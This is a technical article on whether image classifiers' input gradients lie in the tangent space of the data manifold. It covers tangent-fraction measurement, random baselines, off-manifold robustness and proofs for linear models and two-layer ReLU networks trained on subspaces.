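# Datasets with known manifold structure for testing where classifier gradients point

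## Background: input gradients, data manifolds and the missing ground truth

An image classifier takes the pixel values of an image and returns a score for each class, such as "cat" or "truck". Its input gradient is the vector of derivatives of one of those scores with respect to every pixel value. It shows which small changes to the image would move the score most, and researchers often draw it as a picture and offer that picture as an explanation of the classifier's decision. Some of these pictures show the outline of an object, while others look like random noise. One proposed reason is that the readable gradients point along the surface on which the dataset's images lie, and the noisy ones point away from it. Nobody knows that surface for photographs, so researchers test the idea on datasets they construct themselves, whose surface they can write down or compute.

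### The input gradient

Take an image of three pixels, $x = (0.5,\ 0.25,\ 0.25)$, where 0 is black and 1 is white, and a classifier whose score for some class is

$$S(x) = 2x_1 - x_2 + 0.5x_3.$$

The score is 0.875. Brightening the first pixel by 0.1 raises the score by 0.2, and brightening the second by the same amount lowers it by 0.1. The input gradient, $(2, -1, 0.5)$, lists the score's rate of change with respect to each pixel. For a linear classifier like this one, the gradient is the list of weights and is the same at every image.

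*Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) starts from this linear case to explain deep networks with input gradients. A deep network's score is far from linear, but near any one image a linear function approximates it, and the weights of that function are the gradient at that image. (If the score were $x_1x_2 + x_3$, the gradient would be $(x_2, x_1, 1)$, which is $(0.25, 0.5, 1)$ at the image above and something else at another image.) One backward pass through the network gives all the derivatives. The paper takes the absolute value of the derivative at each pixel and calls the resulting picture a saliency map.

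Most classifiers end with a softmax, which turns the scores into probabilities that sum to one. The probability of "cat" can therefore rise merely because the score for "dog" has fallen. For that reason, Simonyan and colleagues maximised the score before the softmax when they searched for the image that best represents a class. Much of the later work on gradients and manifolds also differentiates the score before the softmax.

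### Adversarial examples and robust models

The input gradient also shows how to fool a classifier. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) looked for the smallest change to an image that would make a network mislabel it. They found changes that people can hardly see, and called the altered images adversarial examples. The direction of a change matters much more than its size. On MNIST, a set of small greyscale images of handwritten digits, adversarial changes with a standard deviation of about 0.06 (on a scale where pixels run from 0 to 1) reduced a small network's accuracy to zero. Random noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the digits nearly unreadable, yet about half were still classified correctly.

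Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, accounted for this with an argument about linear classifiers, which the three weights above can illustrate. Repeating them a thousand times gives a classifier for images of 3,000 pixels. If every pixel changes by 0.01, upward where its weight is positive and downward where it is negative, each change raises the score slightly, and the total rise is 35. If the signs are chosen at random, the contributions mostly cancel, and the score typically moves by about 0.7. For a deep network, Goodfellow and colleagues replaced the signs of the weights with the signs of the gradient of the training loss, which measures the network's error. This one-step attack made their MNIST network misclassify 89.4% of the altered digits. When they mixed such digits into the training data, the figure fell to 17.9%.

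That remedy is adversarial training. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave it the form that most later work uses:

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta \in \mathcal{S}} L(\theta,\ x+\delta,\ y)\Big].$$

Here $\theta$ is the network's parameters, $L$ is the loss on an image $x$ with label $y$, and $\mathcal{S}$ is the set of changes an attacker may make, such as all changes that alter no pixel by more than a fixed amount. The inner maximisation finds a change that raises the loss, in practice by taking many small gradient steps and returning to $\mathcal{S}$ whenever a step leaves it. The outer minimisation adjusts the parameters to lower the loss on the changed image. A robust model is a network trained by this procedure or another with the same aim, and a standard model is one trained in the ordinary way.

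Robustness has improved a lot since then, but robust models are less accurate on unaltered images. In 2017, the best network from Mądry and colleagues for CIFAR-10, a set of 32×32 colour photographs in ten classes, was 46% accurate under their strongest attacks. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compares 186 robust models from a public leaderboard with standard ones. The most robust CIFAR-10 model is 75.28% accurate under attack and 93.6% accurate on unaltered images, where the best standard model reaches 99.5%. In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) still count adversarial examples as an unsolved problem.

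Adversarial training's effect on input gradients matters more here than its effect on accuracy. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar et al., 2018) plotted the loss gradients of standard and adversarially trained networks on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and a subset of the ImageNet photographs. The standard networks' gradients looked like noise, while the robust networks' gradients followed edges and other features that a person would pick out, with no processing beyond scaling and clipping. Input gradients that people see as highlighting meaningful parts of the image are usually called perceptually aligned gradients.

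The effect does not depend on one training method. Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2019), in *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?*, found it under randomized smoothing, which makes a classifier more robust by averaging its output over noisy copies of the image. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) describes it in 1-Lipschitz networks, whose output can never change by more than the input does. *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* (2026), a study of attacks that reconstruct training images, also reports that more robust target models generally had more recognisable gradients. The converse seems to hold as well. Ganz, Kawar and Elad (2022), in *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?*, trained classifiers directly to have aligned gradients, and the classifiers became more robust.

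Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023) point out in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* that the term "perceptually aligned gradients" has been used both for how the gradients look and for the ability to produce a passable image of a class by repeatedly following a robust model's gradient. A classifier might do well on only one of these.

Tsipras and colleagues suggested that robust training makes gradients readable because it removes the classifier's sensitivity to pixel changes too small for people to react to, leaving it sensitive to things people notice. This is plausible, but unlike the geometric explanation, it gives no way to compute which directions ought to remain for a particular image.

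### Manifolds, tangent spaces and normal directions

An image of three pixels is a point in three-dimensional space. Suppose that the only images that ever occur in some tiny dataset are those of the form

$$x(t) = (t,\ t^2,\ t(1-t)), \qquad 0 \le t \le 1.$$

The images lie on a curve, which is a manifold, a set that looks like a flat space of lower dimension when one zooms in far enough. Its intrinsic dimension $k$ is 1, because one number fixes a position on it, while the ambient dimension $d$, the number of pixel values, is 3. At $t = 0.5$ the curve passes through the image $(0.5, 0.25, 0.25)$ from the earlier example, where its tangent direction is $(1, 1, 0)$. The two independent directions perpendicular to the tangent are normal directions, and a small step along either one leaves the curve.

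Surfaces of higher dimension work the same way. *Efficient Mean Curvature Computation on High-Dimensional Data Manifolds* (2026) illustrates this with a plane touching a sphere at one point. The tangent space at a point contains the velocities of all smooth paths on the manifold as they pass through that point, so it has $k$ dimensions. The normal space contains all vectors perpendicular to the tangent space and has $d - k$ dimensions.

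Any gradient splits into a part in the tangent space and a part in the normal space. For the three-pixel classifier the split is

$$(2, -1, 0.5) = (0.5,\ 0.5,\ 0) + (1.5,\ -1.5,\ 0.5),$$

with the tangent part first. Most of this gradient points off the wire. Yet only the tangent part affects how the score varies among images that occur, and here is the awkward consequence. Add $1.5(x_2 - x_1^2)$ to the score. On the wire $x_2$ always equals $x_1^2$, so the new classifier gives every image in the dataset exactly the same score as the old one. Its gradient at our image, however, is $(0.5, 0.5, 0.5)$, which has the same tangent part and a much smaller normal part. No quantity of data from the wire can separate the two classifiers, though one gradient points mostly away from the data and the other mostly along them. (Adversarial training also uses points off the wire, which is one reason to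 expect it to make a difference.)

Simard, LeCun and Denker (1992) rotated a scanned handwritten "3" by 7.5 and 15 degrees in each direction. As the angle varies, the image traces a curve through pixel space. The tangent to this curve at the original scan is an array of pixel values, so one can add any multiple of it to the scan. A small multiple gives something very close to a slightly rotated 3. Larger multiples drift away from true rotations because the curve bends away from the tangent. Curves like this bend sharply. For example, when a 3 slides upward, the pixel at the top middle goes from black to white three times. Slant and stroke thickness would add further tangent directions.

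Adding an independent random value to every pixel of the scan instead produces a 3 covered in speckle, which no pen could draw. If the digits formed a ten-dimensional manifold in a space of 1,024 pixels, 1,014 of the 1,024 dimensions at each digit would be normal to the manifold, and a random change would lie almost entirely in those dimensions.

### The hypothesis

The "manifold hypothesis" is an old idea in machine learning that natural data lie near low-dimensional surfaces. *The Manifold Tangent Classifier* (Rifai, Dauphin et al., 2011) already listed it by that name among its starting assumptions. The hypothesis concerns only the data, but *The Manifold Hypothesis for Gradient-Based Explanations* (Bordt, Upadhyay et al., 2022) added the claim that a classifier's input gradient, or an explanation computed from one, looks more structured and explains more the closer it lies to the tangent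 space of the data manifold. A shorter workshop version (Bordt et al., 2023) stated the claim in terms of perceptual alignment.

They argue that a step in a tangent direction turns one realistic image into another, so a person can recognise what has changed. A step in a normal direction produces an image unlike anything in the data, which is hard for a person to interpret. If that is right, robust models have readable gradients because robust training shrinks the normal component. *Counterfactual Explanations on Robust Perceptual Geodesics* (2026) already builds on this idea, using adversarially trained networks on the ground that their gradients follow the manifold.

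The claim is one of degree, and Bordt and colleagues offer it only as a necessary condition. A random vector from the tangent space of a digit also looks structured, but it explains nothing because it is unrelated to any classifier. A gradient that lies largely in the tangent space and still looks like noise would count against the hypothesis, as would a readable gradient that lies mostly outside it. Srinivas and colleagues propose a rival version, in which readable gradients follow only the part of the image that carries the label. They argue that the whole data manifold is the wrong surface because it includes changes to the background.

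### Why photographs cannot settle it

A direct test needs a classifier, its gradient at an image and the tangent space of the data manifold at that image. The classifier and gradient are easy to get, but nobody knows the tangent space for photographs.

Researchers can estimate how many dimensions such a manifold has. Salvatore and colleagues estimated that the images of a single CIFAR-10 class lie on a manifold of roughly 10 or 20 dimensions, depending on the method, in a 3,072-dimensional space. For ImageNet classes, they estimated about 20 dimensions in a 150,528-dimensional space. One of their two methods underestimates the dimension unless the number of samples grows exponentially with it. Even an accurate estimate doesn't identify which directions are tangent to the manifold.

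The standard way to estimate the tangent directions is to collect an image's nearest neighbours and find the directions in which they spread out. Too few neighbours make the estimate noisy, and too many distort it because the manifold curves. Kohli (2025), in *Robust Tangent Space Estimation via Laplacian Eigenvector Gradient Orthogonalization*, notes that choosing well requires knowledge of the data's geometry and noise that is often unavailable. Work on the internal activations of language models suggests that the resulting errors can be large. *How to track your tangent space* (2026) found that tangent spaces computed through the known network were accurate, whereas those estimated from samples were very noisy.

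If a readable gradient lies mostly outside the estimated tangent space, either the hypothesis is false or the estimate is poor, and this result alone is not enough to tell which.

### Images from a short code

We can avoid this problem by starting with the manifold and generating the images from it. In the three-pixel wire example, a formula turns one number, $t$, into an image, and differentiating the formula gives the tangent. A neural network can take the place of the formula.

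An autoencoder is a pair of networks. The encoder compresses an image into a short list of numbers, the code, and the decoder turns the code back into an image. According to Fleuret's *Deep Autoencoders*, the pair is good when the decoder reconstructs the original data from the codes with little error. A variational autoencoder is also trained to keep the codes close to a simple known distribution, so that one can draw a new code at random and decode it into a new image. A generative adversarial network, or GAN, also generates new images from random codes, but without an encoder. It trains a generator, which maps the codes to images, against a second network that learns to distinguish generated images from real ones.

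The three differ little for present purposes. Each supplies a fixed map from a code of $k$ numbers to $d$ pixel values, and the outputs of that map form a surface of at most $k$ dimensions. Changing one number in the code slightly moves the image in one tangent direction. Differentiating with respect to all $k$ numbers gives the whole tangent space, provided the $k$ directions are independent. Bordt and colleagues used a decoder to make digits whose tangent spaces they could compute exactly. The drawback is that a decoder with a short code tends to produce simple or blurred images. The best image generators need codes nearly as long as the image itself, which makes almost every direction a tangent direction, so almost any gradient would pass the test.

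Researchers have therefore studied the question in several ways. In proofs, they choose a flat subspace or a curve and derive where the gradient of a trained classifier must point. In simulations, they train small networks on spheres, planes and other shapes whose tangent spaces have simple formulas, then measure the gradients. Images generated by a decoder or a GAN also have a tangent space that can be computed exactly, and they look more like real data. In planted-feature datasets, the designer decides which part of each image carries the label and checks whether the gradient highlights that part, without specifying a manifold. Other studies use real images and estimate the manifold, usually with an autoencoder, so their measurements are only as good as that estimate.

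## Measuring how much of a gradient lies in the tangent space

The tangent fraction is the length of the gradient's projection into the tangent space, divided by the length of the whole gradient. For a gradient $g$ at an image $x$ with tangent space $\mathcal{T}_x$,

$$t = \frac{\lVert \mathrm{proj}_{\mathcal{T}_x}\, g \rVert}{\lVert g \rVert}.$$

The length of the gradient's projection onto the tangent space, divided by the length of the gradient, is 1 for a gradient that lies wholly in the tangent space and 0 for one perpendicular to it. This ratio is also the cosine of the angle between the gradient and its projection. Bordt and colleagues use it for gradients and for explanations computed from them. In *Generative Model Inversion Through the Lens of the Manifold Hypothesis*, Peng, Han and colleagues (2025) call it the "alignment score" and use it to study attacks that reconstruct faces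 from a trained classifier.

### From a decoder to a number

The tangent directions at a decoded image are the columns of the decoder's Jacobian $J$, which has a row for each of the $d$ pixel values and a column for each of the $k$ code numbers. The entry in row $l$ and column $m$ is the rate at which pixel value $l$ changes as code number $m$ changes.

The software that Bordt and colleagues published fills this table one row at a time, with one backward pass through the decoder per pixel, or 1,024 passes for a 32×32 digit. Forward-mode differentiation, which works column by column, would need only ten passes for their ten-number latent code. Larger images need larger tables. With 64×64 colour faces and a 256-number latent code, Peng and colleagues had a 12,288 × 256 table for every image, and storing the results for about 2,700 images took roughly 30 GB.

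The columns of $J$ usually have different lengths and are not perpendicular to one another, so the next step is to replace them with perpendicular unit vectors that span the same space. The singular value decomposition $J = U\Sigma V^\top$ gives these vectors as the first $k$ columns of $U$, written $U_k$. A QR decomposition also works. The $d \times d$ matrix $P = U_k U_k^\top$ projects any vector onto the tangent space, but there is no need to compute it. The $k$-dimensional vector $U_k^\top g$ has the same norm as the projection $Pg$, so $t = \lVert U_k^\top g\rVert / \lVert g\rVert$.

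Take a decoder with one code number and three pixels, $D(z) = (z,\ z^2,\ 0)$, and a classifier whose gradient at $z = 1$ is $g = (1, 1, 1)$. The Jacobian is the single column $(1, 2z, 0)$, which is $(1, 2, 0)$ at $z = 1$. Dividing by its length gives $u = (1, 2, 0)/\sqrt{5}$. The product $u^\top g$ is $3/\sqrt5$, so the projection is $(0.6,\ 1.2,\ 0)$, with length $\sqrt{1.8}$. The gradient has length $\sqrt3$, and

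$$t = \sqrt{1.8/3} = \sqrt{0.6} \approx 0.77.$$

Multiplying by $JJ^\top$ avoids the decomposition and also sends every vector into the tangent space, but it stretches each singular direction by the square of its singular value. In the example, $J^\top g = 3$ and $JJ^\top g = (3, 6, 0)$, which is nearly four times as long as the gradient, whereas an orthogonal projection never lengthens a vector. With several code numbers, the result can also point in the wrong direction. If the columns of $J$ are $(1,0,0)$ and $(0,3,0)$, the vector $(1,1,1)$ should project to $(1,1,0)$, but $JJ^\top$ sends it to $(1,9,0)$. The result also depends on the units of the code. Measuring $z$ in tenths instead of whole units changes $JJ^\top$ by a factor of 100 without changing the images or their tangent spaces.

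Peng and colleagues note that $JJ^\top$ is an orthogonal projector only if the columns of $J$ are perpendicular and have length 1. $JJ^\top$ appears in their work because an attacker who adjusts the code by gradient descent moves the image, to first order, by a multiple of $JJ^\top g$. They use $U_kU_k^\top$ for the alignment score.

### What a random vector scores

Even a vector that has nothing to do with the data has some tangent part. Take a vector of length 1 whose direction is uniformly random, and choose the axes so that the first $k$ of them span the tangent space. The squares of the $d$ coordinates add up to 1, and by symmetry each has the same average, $1/d$. The squared length of the tangent part is the sum of $k$ of these squares, so

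$$\mathbb{E}[t^2] = \frac{k}{d}, \qquad \sqrt{\mathbb{E}[t^2]} = \sqrt{\frac{k}{d}}.$$

This is the random baseline. It is a root mean square, so the plain average of $t$ is slightly lower. For the generated digits of Bordt and colleagues, with $k = 10$ and $d = 1024$, the two are 0.099 and 0.096, and the difference hardly matters. For a curve among three-pixel images, they are 0.58 and 0.5. About 23% of random vectors would score higher than the 0.77 in the worked example, so that score is not unusually high.

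A tangent fraction is informative only when compared with its baseline, the value expected by chance. Bordt and colleagues enlarged their digits to 256×256 pixels by interpolation, which keeps the manifold ten-dimensional but lowers the baseline from 0.099 to 0.012. For the GANs that Peng and colleagues used, the baselines were 0.090, 0.102 and 0.058. With their 256-number code for faces, the baseline is 0.144, so the fraction of about 0.15 that they measured for one ordinary face classifier is close to chance.

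Getting $k$ and $d$ right matters for the same reason. Bordt and colleagues report a baseline of 0.20 for a set of chest X-rays with 57,344 pixels and a code of 7,168 numbers, but $\sqrt{7168/57344}$ is 0.35. Their figure would be correct if they stored the images in three colour channels, as their pretrained classifier normally expects, which would triple $d$. If 0.35 is correct, much of the apparent alignment on this dataset disappears, because their plot of the alignment runs only from 0.15 to 0.40.

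The measurement becomes less informative as the code gets longer, because the baseline rises with $k$. The baseline is 0.1 when $k$ is 1% of $d$, 0.5 when $k$ is 25% of $d$, and 0.9 when $k$ is 81% of $d$. At $k = d$ every vector scores 1, so the measurement is uninformative.

### Lengths and squared lengths

Srinivas and colleagues measure the same thing from the other side and with squares. Their quantity is

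$$\frac{\lVert g - Pg\rVert^2}{\lVert g\rVert^2} = 1 - t^2,$$

where the equality is Pythagoras's theorem applied to the tangent and normal parts. It is 0 for a perfectly aligned gradient, and in the worked example it is 0.4.

The tangent fraction $t$ is easy to confuse with $t^2$, the tangent share of the gradient's squared length. An adversarially trained classifier averaged $t = 0.68$ on the generated digits. A gradient with that tangent fraction has only about 46% of its squared length in the tangent space, so its normal part is longer than its tangent part. (The two are equally long at $t \approx 0.71$.) The standard classifier averaged 0.31, which corresponds to a share of about 10%. Going from 0.31 to 0.68 therefore roughly doubles $t$ but increases $t^2$ nearly fivefold. For averages over many images, squaring the mean of $t$ gives only a lower bound on the mean of $t^2$.

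The squared version has one clear advantage: it connects the direction of the gradient to the effect of noise.

### Alignment and off-manifold robustness

Add Gaussian noise $u$ to an image on the manifold, with independent values of standard deviation $\sigma$ in each pixel, and let $u_{\text{off}} = P^\perp u$ be the normal part of that noise, where $P^\perp = I - P$. Srinivas and colleagues define the off-manifold robustness of a class score $f$ by the ratio

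$$\frac{\mathbb{E}\big[(f(x+u_{\text{off}}) - f(x))^2\big]}{\mathbb{E}\big[(f(x+u) - f(x))^2\big]}.$$

A small ratio means the normal part of the noise accounts for little of the change in the score. This ratio approaches $1 - t^2$ as $\sigma$ goes to zero (their Theorem 1).

The proof is short. For small noise the score changes by $g^\top u$, plus terms that shrink faster. Because the noise values are independent, $\mathbb{E}[uu^\top] = \sigma^2 I$, and so

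$$\mathbb{E}\big[(g^\top u)^2\big] = g^\top\, \mathbb{E}[uu^\top]\, g = \sigma^2 \lVert g\rVert^2.$$

For the normal part, $g^\top P^\perp u = (P^\perp g)^\top u$ because $P^\perp$ is symmetric, so the same calculation gives $\sigma^2\lVert P^\perp g\rVert^2$. Dividing this by $\sigma^2\lVert g\rVert^2$ gives $\lVert P^\perp g\rVert^2/\lVert g\rVert^2$, which is $1 - t^2$. The argument requires a score that is differentiable at $x$, has a nonzero gradient there, and does not grow too quickly far from $x$.

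In the worked example, noise with $\sigma = 0.01$ changes the score $x_1 + x_2 + x_3$ by a mean square of 0.0003, and the normal part of the noise alone changes it by 0.00012. The ratio of the second to the first is 0.4, as expected.

*Counterfactual Explanations on Robust Perceptual Geodesics* presents this result as a mechanism by which training a classifier to be more robust off the manifold than on it forces the gradients towards the tangent space. That is true, but at small noise, this relative robustness and the gradients' alignment with the tangent space are two measures of the same quantity. The theorem doesn't explain why adversarial training, which never refers to the manifold, should lower the ratio. It also concerns only relative robustness. For example, multiplying every score by 0.01 makes the scores a hundred times less sensitive to all noise but leaves $t$ unchanged.

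The comparison depends, too, on how much noise goes in each direction. In the definition, the normal noise is far longer than the tangent noise, simply because there are more normal directions. In their experiments, Srinivas and colleagues instead gave tangent and normal perturbations the same length. For a small random perturbation of length $r$, the mean squared changes in the score are then

$$r^2 \lVert g\rVert^2\, \frac{t^2}{k} \ \text{ (tangent)} \qquad \text{and} \qquad r^2 \lVert g\rVert^2\, \frac{1-t^2}{d-k} \ \text{ (normal)}.$$

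The tangent figure is larger exactly when $t$ exceeds the random baseline, $\sqrt{k/d}$, so this version of off-manifold robustness is much weaker than the formal definition. With 10 tangent directions out of 1,024, a gradient with $t = 0.31$ is about eleven times as sensitive, in mean square, to tangent perturbations as to normal ones of equal length. But the ratio in the formal definition is 0.90, so the classifier is hardly robust by that definition.

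All of this holds for vanishing noise, but even faint noise can be a long vector. With a standard deviation of 0.1 per pixel, its length is about 3.2 in 1,024 dimensions. Over that distance, the classifier's score may stop being close to linear, and the manifold may curve. On the curve $(z, z^2, 0)$, a tangent step from $z = 1$ to $(1+s,\ 1+2s,\ 0)$ misses the curve by $s^2$ in the second coordinate, which is 0.01 for $s = 0.1$ but 1 for $s = 1$. A normal step can also land back on the curve. From the same starting point, a step of length 2.8 in the normal direction $(-2, 1, 0)$ reaches $(-1.5,\ 2.25,\ 0)$, which is the curve's point at $z = -1.5$, yet the perturbation counts as off-manifold.

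Srinivas and colleagues say that extending the theorem to larger noise would require assumptions about curvature, and they expect image manifolds to be smooth enough for the idea to still apply. Bordt and colleagues cite a study that found mostly low curvature in the manifolds of deep generative models. However, Simard and colleagues got sharply bending curves by moving a handwritten 3, so image manifolds may not always be smooth enough.

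### Choices that change the number

Two studies can report different tangent fractions for the same classifier and manifold if they differentiate different outputs. In *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability* (2020), Srinivas and Fleuret add the same function $q(x)$ to every logit (a class score before the softmax). The softmax depends only on differences between logits, so the probabilities, the loss and the loss gradient stay the same, but every logit gradient changes by $\nabla q$. A suitable $q$ can therefore give a logit gradient any tangent fraction from 0 to 1 without changing any prediction. *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?* (2023) describes the same effect for a single input, where the derivative of a class score can be any number while the derivative of the class probability is zero.

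The gradient of the loss is a weighted sum of the logit gradients. For the usual cross-entropy loss, the weights add to zero, so $\nabla q$ cancels. Peng and colleagues infer from this sum that aligning the logit gradients well with the tangent space will also improve the loss gradient's alignment. That holds if the logit gradients lie exactly in the tangent space, but can fail badly otherwise. Suppose an image has two pixels, only the first pixel's direction is tangent, and the logit gradients of two classes are $(2, 1)$ and $(2, -1)$. Each has a tangent fraction of 0.89. The loss gradient is proportional to their difference, $(0, 2)$, so its tangent fraction is 0.

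The fraction also depends on which class's gradient is used. Bordt and colleagues use the gradient of the predicted class's logit. Srinivas and colleagues use the predicted class in some experiments and the sum of the gradients over all classes in others. They saw no qualitative difference between the two when they compared gradients with the output of an image generator, but in general the difference can be large. For example, the sum of the two gradients above is $(4, 0)$, which has a fraction of 1.

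This small example also contradicts a lemma from Peng and colleagues. They trained classifiers to have a high fraction for the summed gradient because finding the fraction for every class took a lot of computation. They justify this by claiming that, when all the gradients are equally long, the fraction for the sum cannot exceed the average of the separate fractions. In this example, the fraction for the sum is 1 and the average is 0.89. The summed gradient is also the most affected by the softmax problem, since adding $q$ to every score shifts the sum by $\nabla q$ once per class. The training did raise the fractions of the loss gradients during attacks, but the lemma does not explain why.

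*GeoEdit* (2026), which presents a method for editing generated images, states that the decomposition gives the true tangent space if the Jacobian has full rank. A trained decoder may have code numbers that do almost nothing, and these produce singular values close to zero. The orthonormalising step then scales their negligible effect up to a full-length tangent direction. Suppose the decoder $(z, z^2, 0)$ gets a second code number $w$ that sets the third pixel to $0.0001w$. The change in the images would be imperceptible, but the tangent space now contains the whole third axis, and the tangent fraction of $(1,1,1)$ rises from 0.77 to 0.97. The random baseline also rises, from 0.58 to 0.82.

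One remedy is to drop directions whose singular values fall below some threshold and count only the rest in $k$. *Semi-supervised Learning with GANs* (2017) recommends keeping only the dominant directions when the manifold is approximate, and uses ten in all its experiments. The choice of threshold is a judgement, so the singular values, which a plain QR decomposition does not give, are worth reporting along with the fraction.

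Using the loss gradient instead removes the freedom to add $q$, but the fraction still depends on more than the classifier's behaviour on the data. In the three-pixel wire example, the added term that left every score on the wire unchanged raises the fraction from 0.31 to 0.82. *How to track your tangent space* similarly argues that one can change the output of the J-lens, a tool for reading the internal states of language models, almost arbitrarily by changing only how the network behaves off the manifold. For real images, errors in the estimated tangent space add to these problems.

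### Why a high fraction is not enough

A random linear combination of the columns of $U_k$ lies in the tangent space by construction, so its tangent fraction is 1, a perfect score. But this vector is computed without a classifier and does not explain anything.

Bordt and colleagues raise this objection to their own measure. They point out that a random tangent vector fails the parameter-randomisation test, which replaces a network's trained weights with random ones and checks whether the explanation changes. The vector does not depend on the weights, so it would not change. They conclude that an explanation has to be related to both the model and the structure of the data, and that the tangent fraction checks only the relation to the data. The abstract of their workshop version drops the word "necessary" and calls alignment just "a criterion", which is easier to misread.

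A vector can pass both checks and still misstate how pixels affect the score. If a gradient lies in the tangent space, reversing its sign gives a vector that also depends on the weights and has a fraction of 1, but it marks every pixel that raises the score as one that lowers it.

Projecting any gradient into the tangent space also produces a tangent fraction of 1, unless the projection is zero. Here the projection is useful because it keeps the part of the gradient that matters for images that occur. Bordt and colleagues hold that the discarded normal part is not an explanation, even if the model responds strongly to it. That is reasonable for showing people which realistic changes matter, but it is a poor rule for studying adversarial examples. At a tangent fraction of 0.31, a small step along the normal part of the gradient raises the classifier's score 95% as much as a step of the same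 length along the full gradient, while the best tangent step raises it only 31% as much.

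## Proofs on linear subspaces and constructed curves

When the training images lie in a linear subspace, gradient descent never changes the weights that produce the part of a classifier's gradient perpendicular to that subspace. That part therefore depends on the random initial values of those weights.

### A linear model on a subspace

Let the classifier's score be $S(x) = w^\top x$, and train it on images $x_i$ with labels $y_i$ of $+1$ or $-1$. One step of gradient descent with step size $\eta$ is

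$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \eta \sum_i L'\big(y_i\, w_t^\top x_i\big)\, y_i\, x_i,$$

where $L'$ is the derivative of the loss. Each term of the sum is a number times a training image, so the update lies in the span of the images. If they all lie in a $k$-dimensional subspace, the update has no normal part. Since $w$ is also the input gradient, the normal part of the gradient keeps its initial value however long training lasts.

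Suppose images have two pixels, which are always equal, and we train the model to give the image $(1, 1)$ a score of 1. Starting from weights $(0.5, -0.3)$, every update adds the same amount to both weights, and training ends at $(0.9, 0.1)$. The tangent part grows from $(0.1, 0.1)$ to $(0.5, 0.5)$, while the normal part stays at $(0.4, -0.4)$. The tangent fraction therefore rises from 0.24 to 0.78. Starting from $(-2, 2.2)$ instead, training ends at $(-1.6, 2.6)$, with a tangent fraction of only 0.23, but the two trained models give the same score to every image whose pixels are equal. The fraction also depends on the brightness scale. If white is 2 instead of 1, smaller tangent weights are enough, and the first model ends with a fraction of 0.53.

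Weight decay changes this by multiplying all the weights by $1 - \eta\lambda$ at each step, where $\lambda$ sets the strength of the decay. Gradient updates from the data keep restoring the tangent part but not the normal part, which after $t$ steps is $(1-\eta\lambda)^t$ times its initial value. With $\eta = 0.1$ and $\lambda = 0.001$, the normal part halves about every 6,900 steps.

The choice of optimiser also matters, because Adam, which Bordt and colleagues used for their digit classifiers, rescales each weight's update separately. If all images are multiples of $(2, 1)$, Adam's first step is along $(1, 1)$ or its opposite, which is outside the span of the images.

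The corner pixels in MNIST are black in every digit, which makes them a simple case of unused directions. If black is 0, training never changes a linear model's weights on those pixels, and a picture of the gradient shows their random initial values. But many people subtract the average brightness from the images before training, which gives the corners a constant value other than 0. The images then lie in a plane that misses the origin, so their span includes a direction normal to that plane. Training now changes the weights on the corner pixels, and together they act like an extra bias term.

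### Two-layer ReLU networks

Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, extended the argument to networks of the form

$$N(x) = \sum_{i=1}^m u_i \max(w_i^\top x,\ 0).$$

Each of the $m$ hidden neurons has a weight vector $w_i$ whose entries start as independent Gaussian values with variance $1/d$. The output weights $u_i$ are $\pm 1/\sqrt m$ with random signs and stay fixed while full or stochastic gradient descent trains the $w_i$ on the logistic loss. The images lie in a $k$-dimensional subspace, with no restriction on their number or arrangement within it.

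The update to each $w_i$ is again a combination of training images, so its normal part $\hat w_i$ never moves. At an image $x$ in the subspace, the input gradient is the sum of $u_i w_i$ over the active neurons, those with $w_i^\top x \ge 0$. Its normal part is the sum of $u_i \hat w_i$ over the same neurons. Since $x$ has no normal part, the $\hat w_i$ have no influence on which neurons are active, either during training or afterwards. The normal part of the gradient is therefore a sum of random vectors, chosen without regard to their values. If $a$ neurons are active, each of its $d-k$ normal coordinates has variance $a/(md)$, and its mean squared length is $a(d-k)/(md)$. Theorem 4.1 gives up a factor of two to get a bound that holds with high probability:

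$$\lVert P^\perp \nabla N(x)\rVert \ \ge\ \sqrt{\frac{a}{m}\cdot\frac{d-k}{2d}} \qquad \text{with probability at least } 1 - e^{-(d-k)/16}.$$

The bound depends on the share of directions that are normal. Suppose half the neurons are active and images have 1,024 pixels. The normal part then has a typical length of 0.70 if the subspace has 10 dimensions, 0.50 if it has 512, and 0.07 if it has 1,014, which leaves only ten normal directions. Enlarging the images to 256×256 while keeping the subspace at $k = 10$ dimensions hardly changes this length, because 99% of the directions were already normal. But the image vectors get longer, roughly in proportion to $\sqrt d$, so a perturbation of a given length becomes smaller relative to the image.

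This lower bound applies only to the normal part of the gradient. When two classes lie close together in the subspace, the score must change steeply between them, so the tangent part is large. A network can therefore meet the bound and still have a tangent fraction near 1.

A long normal gradient doesn't guarantee that a small normal perturbation will change the predicted class either, because neurons switch on and off along the way. Dohmatob, Guo and Goibert (2022), in *Origins of Low-dimensional Adversarial Perturbations*, derived such guarantees for any subspace, under smoothness conditions. These guarantees depend on the share of the gradient's length that lies in the subspace, which for the normal space is $\sqrt{1-t^2}$. Melamed and colleagues proved a stronger result for their own networks. A single normal direction, built from the $\hat w_i$, flips the predicted class of any image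 in the subspace, provided that enough neurons of the right sign are active. The length of the step grows in proportion to the network's output at the image.

For a network with $m$ hidden neurons and $d$ inputs, the proof needs at least $32(m-1)\log(m^2 d)$ normal directions. If the data are 1,024-pixel images in a ten-dimensional subspace, the network can have at most four hidden neurons. Melamed and colleagues call this a limitation of their technique. Theorem 4.1 does not have this restriction.

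### Removing the leftover weights

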